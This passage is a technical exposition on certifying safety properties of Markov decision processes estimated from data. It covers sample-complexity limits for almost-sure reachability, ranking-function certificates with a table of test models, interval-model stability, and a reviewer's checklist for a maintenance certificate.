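Other long-run quantities are less sensitive. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) bounds how much a wrong model can affect costs over an infinite horizon. With a discount factor γ and known costs, the lowest achievable cost changes by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a measure of the one-step error. Small model errors have small effects because discounting gives the distant future little weight. The paper proves a similar result for average costs when, from every state and action, the process has at least some fixed chance of restarting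 from the same distribution.

Reaching a goal with probability 1, called almost-sure reachability, has no such protection. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask whether an analyst can prove this property for a given policy from samples alone. Their counterexample has three states, here called Start, Waiting and Goal. In the simplest version, Start always leads to Waiting. From Waiting, the system moves to Goal with probability $r$ and otherwise stays in Waiting. The system eventually reaches Goal with probability 1 if $r$ is positive, but never reaches it if $r$ is zero.

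Until the first move to Goal, the records look the same in both cases. A run of $N$ transitions misses that move with probability $(1-r)^{N-1}$, so to see it with probability at least $1-\delta$, the analyst needs

$$N \ge 1+\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

For δ = 0.05, this is about 300 transitions if $r$ is 0.01 and about 3 million if $r$ is $10^{-6}$. Since $r$ can be arbitrarily small, no sample size based only on δ and the numbers of states and actions is always enough.

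The certificate is a ranking function $g$, which gives each state a nonnegative rank that must fall on average at every step outside the goal. A program could output a correct ranking without any data, because the ranks 2, 1 and 0 for Start, Waiting and Goal are valid for every positive $r$. The printed proof is therefore not quite right that producing a correct ranking requires seeing the rare move. The proof works if the program must also withhold a certificate when $r$ is zero, as any useful certifier must. The companion result, about checking a proposed ranking, needs no such addition, because a checker already has to accept these ranks when $r$ is positive and reject them when it is zero.

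The outside assumption introduced earlier, that every nonzero transition probability is at least $p_{\min}$, removes the obstacle. If $r$ is either zero or at least 0.01, about 300 moves from Waiting are enough to tell which. For larger models, let $D$ be the largest number of steps in any state's shortest path to the goal. From any state, the system reaches the goal within $D$ steps with probability at least $p_{\min}^D$. If it doesn't, the same bound applies to the next $D$ steps, so the expected time to the goal is at most $D/p_{\min}^D$.

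That expected time is a valid ranking function, because it falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Akshay and colleagues compute it on the estimated model. Let $g_{\max}$ be its largest value and $\varepsilon_{\text{tot}}$ the sum of the L1 errors over all state-action pairs. Under the true model, the average decrease is at least $1 - g_{\max}\varepsilon_{\text{tot}}$, so the ranking function remains valid if this bound is positive.

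The accuracy required in advance is $(p_{\min}/2)^D/(2D)$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and a goal three steps away ($D = 3$), that is about $2\times10^{-8}$. Achieving it would take more than $10^{16}$ observations per column under Weissman's inequality. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on $D$ is necessary.

They tested how strict the condition is on seven small models:

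| Model | $\varepsilon_{\text{tot}}$ | $g_{\max}$ | Guaranteed decrease | Smallest actual decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, forward probabilities 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle, one bottleneck of 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, forward probabilities 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Model without loops | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
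| Chain | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The condition fails in three models, but the ranking is valid in all seven. In the 100-state model, one rare transition makes the largest rank, which is the longest expected time to the goal, 10,666.7 steps. Multiplying this by the error of 0.010 gives 106.667, so the guaranteed decrease is $1 - 106.667 = -105.667$. This is the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability moves between the goal and the most distant state. The actual errors moved probability between states of similar rank, and the smallest decrease was 0.958.

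Because the lowest rank is 0, the halving that applies to event probabilities also applies here, so the expected rank can change by at most half of $g_{\max}\varepsilon_{\text{tot}}$. With this tighter bound, the bottleneck model has a guaranteed decrease of 0.175 and passes, but the other two models still fail. An analyst who knows which transitions are possible can tighten the bound further by replacing $g_{\max}$, for each state, with the spread of ranks among its possible successors.

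Akshay and colleagues created each "true" model by slightly perturbing the learned one, so the seven successes are weak evidence about errors in real data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that analysts can ignore a failed condition.

Interval models have a related weakness. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval model stable if each transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, the uncertainty can't add or remove a transition, so an event is certain to happen exactly when it would be in an ordinary Markov decision process with the same transitions. If an interval runs from zero to a positive number, as Clopper–Pearson intervals do for unseen transitions, the worst case may remove the transition.

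For the original machine, the intervals for both failure entries start above zero. If these intervals are valid, the machine eventually fails with probability 1, so no routine with these columns can meet a ceiling below 1 on the chance of ever failing. The operator has to set the ceiling over a finite horizon instead.

### What a reviewer should find in a certificate

A reviewer should be able to repeat the calculation and see which assumptions it relies on. The table uses the machine's certificate with 2,600 observations per column as an example.

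| Item | What the certificate should state | Entry for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The exact event, including whether it refers to one step or the whole path, and the starting state | Failed at any of the next five steps, starting from Good |
| Limits | The floor and ceiling, and when the operator set them | Ceiling of 0.15, set before the analyst saw any results; no floor |
| Horizon | The number of steps and the length of a step | Five steps, with the inspection interval |
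| Policy class | The policies covered, the information they use, and whether the same data influenced the choice | One maintenance routine, fixed before data collection |
| Data source | Dates, sites, sample sizes, stopping rule, how past crews chose actions, and checks for missing history, misreadings and differences between individuals | The first 2,600 steps out of Good and out of Worn, with the results of each check |
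| Coverage | The value of δ and everything that shares it | δ = 0.05, divided among six exact intervals |
| Margin derivation | The method, its assumptions, and separate allowances for sampling and model-form error | Worst-case recursion, giving 0.1493; no allowance for model-form error |
| Unresolved cases | Every policy left unresolved, and why | None, since the analyst tested only this routine |
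| Expiry conditions | A date, the changes that end the certificate, and who monitors them | Ends with any change in load, parts or crew; a slack of 0.0007 leaves almost no room for drift |

Vides distinguishes two causes of unresolved cases. If the model predicts too poorly near a limit, the analyst needs new data, better regime labels or a more detailed state. If the model is adequate but none of the tested policies passes, the operator has to look for other policies or more resources.
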